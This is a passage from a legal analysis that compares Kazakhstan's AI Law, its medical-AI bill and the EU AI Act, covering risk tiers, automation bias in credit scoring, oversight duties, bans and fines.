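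Companies can also easily avoid both laws by adding a person to the process. If a loan officer approves each score with one click, the bank can argue that it has taken part in the processing and that the decision is not fully automated. The word "or" in Article 43 could support a reading in which a decision is fully automated whenever no human assessed the circumstances, even if someone approved the result. That reading would protect applicants better, but it is not the most natural one.

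Sceptics such as Shpakov point to automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated system over one's own experience and professional knowledge. When a computer reports a high risk, people find it easier to accept the rating than to challenge it. Speed makes this worse, because software can produce recommendations faster than people can check them. An officer who has to approve 240 applications in an eight-hour day has two minutes for each. The law treats that officer as the decision-maker, although the program may in effect be making the decisions. A specialist who reviews the case later could defer to the same score.

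Smyshlyayeva's principle offers a partial answer. If the bank is responsible for bad decisions, it has a reason to give its officers more time and to train them to disagree with the software. A court could strengthen that incentive by adopting Khamidullina and Greshnikov's view that an owner could be at fault for refusing to introduce mandatory human oversight. But the AI Law does not require human control to be effective, or specify how much time, information or authority the overseer needs. Whether liability makes up for this depends on how often injured people sue and win.

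Shpakov cites no measurements of automation bias in Kazakhstan, but a bank or clinic could measure it by inserting known errors into a system's recommendations, under safe conditions, and counting how many its staff catch. The share of recommendations that staff reject is weaker evidence, because a low share could mean either that staff defer too much or that the system is usually right. For reviews under the Digital Code, the useful figures would be how many people request a review and how often the specialist changes the decision.

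### The healthcare bill as a test of sector laws

The regulation of medical AI will test whether sector laws can supply what the general law leaves out. A bill with safety requirements for medical AI passed its first reading in the Kurultai, the country's parliament, on 25 November 2026 (Pokidaev, 2026, *Kazakhstan Moves to Regulate AI in Healthcare*). Under the bill, doctors would remain responsible for diagnoses and treatment decisions, which applies Smyshlyayeva's principle to a single profession.

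The Ministry of Healthcare says more than 700 medical facilities use AI, with over ten applications between them. Cerebra, a Kazakh system that looks for signs of stroke in brain scans, is used in 17 stroke centres and has analysed scans from more than 23,500 patients since September 2025. Alima automates medical paperwork for 4,205 doctors. In a pilot project, it cut the time spent on paperwork for an uncomplicated appointment from six minutes to 90 seconds.

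Cerebra has low autonomy as long as a doctor makes the diagnosis, but its risk level is debatable. A stroke centre could argue for medium risk because its doctors can read the scans themselves if the program stops. Another could choose high risk because a patient might die if treatment is delayed. The tests for medium and high risk don't cover what may be the greater danger, that Cerebra misses a stroke while working normally and the doctor trusts the result.

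Draft rules that the Ministry of Healthcare published in May 2026 address that danger. AI systems would have to undergo clinical tests of their diagnostic accuracy, and approved systems would be entered in a register and monitored for safety. Timur Sultangaziyev, the first vice minister of healthcare, told parliament that applications would also have to prove their effectiveness in pilot projects before wider use. A hospital could not vouch for its own system, whatever risk level it had chosen. This is a good argument for the sector approach, and it extends beyond Smyshlyayeva's point about high-autonomy systems, because these programs mostly advise.

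It is less certain how much of this the law itself will contain. Smyshlyayeva values sector regimes because they set requirements in statutes, but the May rules are a ministerial draft. During the debate, lawmaker Asylkhan Kozhakhmetov proposed writing the basic principles for using AI directly into legislation. Two readings remain, and another lawmaker, Arman Dzhansengirov, expects parliament to finish by the end of 2026.

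The bill would also make healthcare professionals responsible for the accuracy of the information they enter into digital systems. A doctor who uses Alima could therefore be held responsible for errors in notes that the program drafted. The doctor would then have to spend some of the four and a half minutes saved at each appointment checking the notes.

The final text will show whether the accuracy tests become a statutory duty. Whether they make patients safer is a medical question, best answered by comparing missed strokes and false alarms among doctors working with and without Cerebra. Testing the program alone would not show how often doctors accept its mistakes. Even a good result in medicine would not settle what happens in sectors such as recruitment, unless parliament legislates for them as well.

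## How the scheme compares with the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, also sorts AI systems by risk, but it does so mostly by their use, while Kazakhstan's law does so by what their failure would cause. The EU law gives most duties to the provider, which places a system on the market or puts it into service under its own name, and fewer to the deployer, which uses the system professionally. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, is a July 2026 law that changed several of the Act's definitions and postponed the duties for high-risk systems.

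### The EU tiers and when they apply

The European Commission's *AI Act*, an official overview, describes four levels of risk: unacceptable, high, limited, and minimal or none. In the articles themselves, which Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces with the changes marked, the tiers are less tidy:

- Banned practices: Article 5 prohibits nine practices by the Commission's count. Eight bans have applied since 2 February 2025. The ninth, on AI that generates child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent, has applied since 2 December 2026.
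- High-risk systems: Article 6 has two routes into this tier. One covers AI that is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, if the product laws in Annex I require an outside body to assess that product. The other covers the uses in Annex III, such as sorting job applications or scoring exams. The duties start on 2 December 2027 for Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for Annex I.
- Systems with transparency duties: under Article 50, people must learn that they are dealing with a chatbot or looking at a deepfake, and generators must mark their output in machine-readable form. These duties have applied since 2 August 2026.
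- All other systems: these have no duties of their own, although providers and deployers of any AI system must support their staff's AI literacy.

Generative AI systems on the market before August had until 2 December 2026 to add the marks. The other transparency duties had no such delay, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a summary by the Slovenian regulator AKOS.

The EU has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, and regulates them by their capabilities, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). Kazakhstan's risk and autonomy scales apply only to AI systems, so they include no equivalent rules for models.

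The EU AI Act's high-risk duties also leave out many older systems. Under Article 111(2), a system that is already on the market when the duties start must comply only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

### A credit-scoring system that discriminates

Suppose a bank uses AI to score loan applicants. The software never breaks down, but it rejects 40% of applicants from one district and 20% of applicants elsewhere with the same incomes and repayment records. It learned this pattern from the past decisions of loan officers who avoided the district.

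Under Kazakhstan's tests the system is medium risk at most, but the discrimination is still unlawful. In the Republic of Kazakhstan's translation, Article 6 excludes discrimination on grounds including place of residence and property status. Almost every credit score reflects property status, so a court would have to separate discrimination from ordinary lending judgment.

The AI Law contains no specific duty to look for such bias before it harms anyone. Article 18 requires the bank to analyse predictable risks, and a careful bank would include bias, but the article does not mention it. Article 10 refers to high-quality and representative data sets, but that would not help much here, since the old decisions accurately represent the bank's past lending.

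The EU AI Act classes the system as high risk because of what it does. According to the law firm William Fry, the Commission's draft guidelines put any system that evaluates a natural person's creditworthiness in this tier, whatever other functions it has. Article 10 requires the provider to examine its data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take measures against them. Under Article 9, the provider must also test the system before launch against metrics set in advance. Comparing rejection rates by district would probably expose the problem.

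None of this guarantees fair scores. The provider chooses the metrics and could choose ones that leave out the district. The duties do not apply yet, and they may never apply if the bank starts using the software before 2 December 2027 and does not change its design. Until they apply, a rejected applicant in the EU depends mainly on discrimination and data protection law, much like an applicant in Kazakhstan.

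The EU applicant will have a clearer way to get an answer, though. According to Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)*, affected persons have the right to complain to a market surveillance authority and to obtain an explanation of an individual decision based on an Annex III system. Kazakhstan's AI Law gives the right to an explanation to the "user", who may be the bank's employee rather than the applicant.

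### Where the two tests agree

The laws are most similar on critical infrastructure, where the EU also considers the consequences of a failure. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* explains that safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity are high risk because their failure could endanger lives and disrupt social and economic activities.

An AI system that closes valves when the pressure in a city's gas network rises too far is high risk under both laws. It is high risk in Kazakhstan because its failure could burst a pipe and cause a man-made emergency, and in the EU because it is a safety component.

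The two laws differ when a failure would be costly but not dangerous. Under Article 6(1a) of the EU Act, added in 2026, a system that only optimises performance is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety. A program that helps a gas company buy fuel cheaply would therefore stay out of the EU's high-risk tier. In Kazakhstan it could be high risk if its failure seriously damaged the economy. The same is probably true of software that routes bank payments. Kazakhstan's test also counts consequences for defence, whereas the EU Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military purposes.

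### Who decides the tier

Both laws let companies make the first assessment. Under Kazakhstan's law, a system's owner or possessor predicts the consequences of a failure, while under the EU Act, the provider compares the system with a fixed list. The EU result is easier to check. An official can see from a product brochure that software scores borrowers, but checking the Kazakh assessment requires knowing a bank's backup arrangements to judge what an outage would do.

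An EU provider can still argue that a system on the Annex III list is not high risk. Article 6(3) allows this if the system poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it does not materially influence decisions. The system must also meet at least one of four conditions:

1. it performs a narrow procedural task;
2. it improves the result of a human activity that is already complete;
3. it detects patterns in earlier decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
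4. it does preparatory work for an assessment.

The exemption never covers profiling, the automated processing of personal data to evaluate someone. The credit-scoring system cannot use it, but a program that only turns scanned loan applications into text probably could. A provider that claims the exemption must document its reasoning before launch, register the system in an EU database and give the document to the authorities on request. The 2026 amendments shortened the registration form but kept the duty to register. Kazakhstan does not require owners to keep a comparable record of why they chose a lower level.

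The list leaves some room for judgment, especially over what "materially" influences a decision. The Commission had to publish guidelines by 2 February 2026 but released only a draft, on 19 May. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026) notes that the draft is not binding and that the Commission scheduled the final version for the end of 2026.

It is debatable whether a stroke-detection program like Cerebra is high risk in Kazakhstan. In the EU, it would be high risk under the product route even if doctors could easily work without it, because EU medical device law generally requires an outside body to assess diagnostic software.

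### What duties follow

Most duties under the EU AI Act depend on a system's risk tier, while most duties under the Kazakh law apply to every system. A Kazakh shop must therefore update its chatbot's risk analysis every year, which the EU AI Act does not require for an ordinary shop chatbot. For high-risk systems, the EU requirements are stricter on nearly every point.

| Subject | EU duties for high-risk systems | Kazakhstan's AI Law |
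|---|---|---|
| Risk management | Continuous, with tests before launch | Continuous, with an update at least once a year |
| Human oversight | The system's design must let people oversee it effectively | A general duty of control, with no standard |
| Accuracy and robustness | Appropriate levels of both, plus cybersecurity | Security and reliability, with no accuracy requirement |
| Proof of compliance | Conformity assessment before launch | An audit only for the trusted list |
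| Main responsibility | Provider, with separate duties for the deployer | Owner and possessor together |

Article 18 of Kazakhstan's law, on risk management, is so similar to Article 9 of the EU AI Act that Kazakhstan's drafters very likely worked from the EU text. Both cover known and foreseeable risks, intended use, foreseeable misuse and "appropriate and targeted" measures. Article 9 also requires tests and the use of data collected after launch, and it allows some risk to remain as long as the provider can judge it acceptable. The goal of Article 18 is to "prevent and eliminate" the risks the owner has identified, which is more demanding as written but gives the owner no way to tell when it has done enough.

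The EU AI Act's rules on human oversight address automation bias, which Kazakhstan's AI Law does not mention. Article 14, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, says overseers must be able to understand the system's limits and stay aware of automation bias. They must also be able to override the system's output or stop it, as far as this is appropriate and proportionate. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) treats the reference to automation bias as an attempt to "de-bias" human oversight. Awareness may not be enough to do that, because a hurried loan officer may know about the bias and still approve every score. Article 14 sets no minimum time for a review.

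In a conformity assessment, the provider demonstrates that it meets the EU requirements. Among the uses in Annex III, only biometric systems currently need outside assessors, according to the recitals to the EU's amending law. The providers of the credit-scoring system and the gas valve controller would therefore assess their own compliance. Kazakhstan may be stricter on the valve controller if the state has classed it as a critical facility, because cybersecurity law would then probably require an audit. That audit would cover the controller's security but not the quality of its decisions.

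The EU also divides responsibility more clearly. If a software company sells the credit-scoring system to the bank, the company is the provider and the bank is the deployer. If the bank builds the system, it is both. The provider still has duties after a sale, whereas Kazakhstan's AI Law is unclear about developers who have sold their system. Article 25(4) of the EU law requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and the companies that supply its models or components, except for some open-source suppliers. The agreement must specify the information and technical help the provider needs. Katz complains that Kazakhstan lets the parties leave AI errors out of their contracts, and the EU requirement partly avoids this problem.

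The two laws differ most in their fines. According to Eduverse, the EU caps fines at 35 million euros or 7% of worldwide turnover for banned practices, and at 15 million euros or 3% for most other violations. The higher figure applies to large companies, so a bank with a turnover of 2 billion euros could pay up to 60 million euros for breaching its high-risk duties. In Kazakhstan, the same bank would pay about 865 dollars for a first violation of the rule against using AI in a way that produces discriminatory information.

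### What the autonomy scale adds

The EU AI Act defines an AI system as one designed to operate "with varying levels of autonomy", but it does not divide autonomy into levels. Under Article 7, the Commission must consider how autonomously a system acts, and whether a person can override it, when deciding whether to add a use to Annex III. Article 14 requires oversight that fits the system's autonomy as well as its risk.

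Kazakhstan's AI Law attaches no duties to its autonomy levels, so the scale is legally useful mainly because other laws can refer to it. For instance, a transport statute could require an emergency stop on every high-autonomy vehicle without defining the term again. The scale could also help the parties to a contract specify what is being sold.

The EU AI Act also covers some of these systems, but through the human oversight requirements in Article 14. A credit-scoring system whose rejections nobody could reverse would have difficulty meeting those requirements, while under Kazakhstan's law it would only be classed as having high autonomy. The EU Act has no general rule against irreversible decisions, however. For example, Article 14 would not require human oversight of a shop chatbot that hands out discount codes no one can withdraw.

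The laws also treat reversibility differently. If the bank cancels a wrongful rejection after a month, the applicant may already have lost the flat they wanted to buy. The system still has medium autonomy under Kazakhstan's definition, because a person could cancel its decision. Under Article 7(2)(i) of the EU law, outcomes that harm health, safety or fundamental rights do not count as easily reversible. This criterion only guides changes to Annex III, but it accounts for damage that remains after a decision is reversed, which Kazakhstan's scale does not.

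The Institute of Parliamentarism proposed that the draft law make owners' duties depend on autonomy, which would have brought Kazakhstan closer to the EU Act's Article 14. Article 14 also fits GRATA's view of who the "person" in a low-autonomy system should be, since it concerns people who have the task of oversight, not customers. Unlike Kazakhstan's Article 17(2), however, it expressly describes that task.

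### Three bans with different wording

Kazakhstan prohibits systems that detect a person's emotions without consent, in any setting, unless another law allows it. The EU ban covers only workplaces and education institutions, but it applies there even with consent, except for medical or safety reasons.

A call centre in the EU cannot legally rate its agents' performance with software that infers their moods from their voices, even if every agent consents. Kazakhstan allows this with consent, although an employee who is worried about their job may not feel free to refuse. If the software analyses callers' moods instead, Kazakhstan still requires consent, while the EU allows it but classes it as high risk, because *Annex III* includes emotion recognition. The EU definition of emotion recognition covers only inferences from biometric data, such as a voice, so a chatbot that guesses moods from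 typed messages would not be high risk on this ground.

Both laws describe the social scoring they ban in almost the same words, as the evaluation or classification of people over time by their social behaviour or personal characteristics. But the EU ban applies only if the score leads to bad treatment that is unjustified, disproportionate or in a setting unrelated to the one the data came from. Kazakhstan's ban has no such condition, so read literally it could cover the bank's credit scores, which classify people by years of behaviour and by predicted characteristics. The bank would have to rely on the exception for cases provided for by other laws, presumably those on banking and credit histories. A court might decide that repaying a loan is not "social behaviour", but the scores could still be covered because they use personal characteristics.

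The ninth EU ban shows how Kazakhstan could narrow its very broad ban on systems that create prohibited content. The EU ban stops companies from marketing a system that is intended to make the abusive images, or one that foreseeably and reproducibly makes them and lacks reasonable safeguards. A general-purpose image generator with adequate filters is therefore lawful, even if a determined user occasionally gets past them. Kazakhstan's wording does not distinguish that generator from one built for abuse.

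### A short law or a list of uses

The case for a short framework law is that Kazakhstan, with about 20 million people, cannot easily support the institutions the EU scheme needs. Even in the EU, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 for the technical standards on high-risk systems, according to the European Parliament's research service. They published one, on quality management, in October 2026, and were still developing the rest. The missing standards were one reason the EU postponed the Annex III duties by sixteen months. Kazakhstan's law, by contrast, took effect two months after the president signed it.

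The EU has also moved towards sector rules in one field, machinery. The 2026 amendments took machinery out of the AI Act's main high-risk regime and required the Commission to add equivalent rules to machinery law. Kazakhstan's healthcare bill is based on similar reasoning but, unlike Kazakhstan, the EU already had a general standard for the sector rules to match.

Supporters of a use-based list can reply that it protects rights more predictably. The same credit-scoring software falls in the same tier at any two EU banks, while two Kazakh banks might assign it different levels because one has more loan officers to take over during an outage. Those extra officers don't help an applicant who faces discrimination. Where parliament has not passed a sector law, the applicant can rely only on the general law.

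A list, however, covers only the uses lawmakers thought of. The Commission can add new ones, but only within the eight areas already in Annex III. Kazakhstan's failure test has no such limit, so it would cover a new kind of infrastructure as soon as people came to depend on it.

Kazakhstan could keep its law short and still list some high-risk uses. Parliament could add a few to Article 17, such as credit, recruitment and public benefits, and keep the failure test for infrastructure. But the high-risk label brings so few duties in Kazakhstan that it would achieve little on its own, so Parliament would also have to require something specific, such as a test for bias before launch.

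Kazakh lawyers have focused more on liability. Khamidullina and Greshnikov, writing about the enacted law, recommend strict liability for developers. The EU AI Act has no such rule because it leaves compensation to other laws. Strict liability would suit a country with few inspectors, because injured people would do much of the enforcement themselves. It would help less with discrimination, which a rejected applicant can rarely detect from a single decision.

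The EU AI Act also applies to providers and deployers outside the EU if people use the system's output in the EU, so a company in Almaty that scores borrowers for a German lender would have to classify its software under both laws.

Kazakhstan could also wait for evidence before copying the EU duties. From December 2027, the duties will apply to new credit-scoring systems in the EU but not to older ones whose designs have not changed. Researchers could estimate whether the duties reduce discrimination by comparing how often the new and older systems reject similar applicants. They would have to allow for other differences between old and new software, and for banks that rushed to launch before the deadline.
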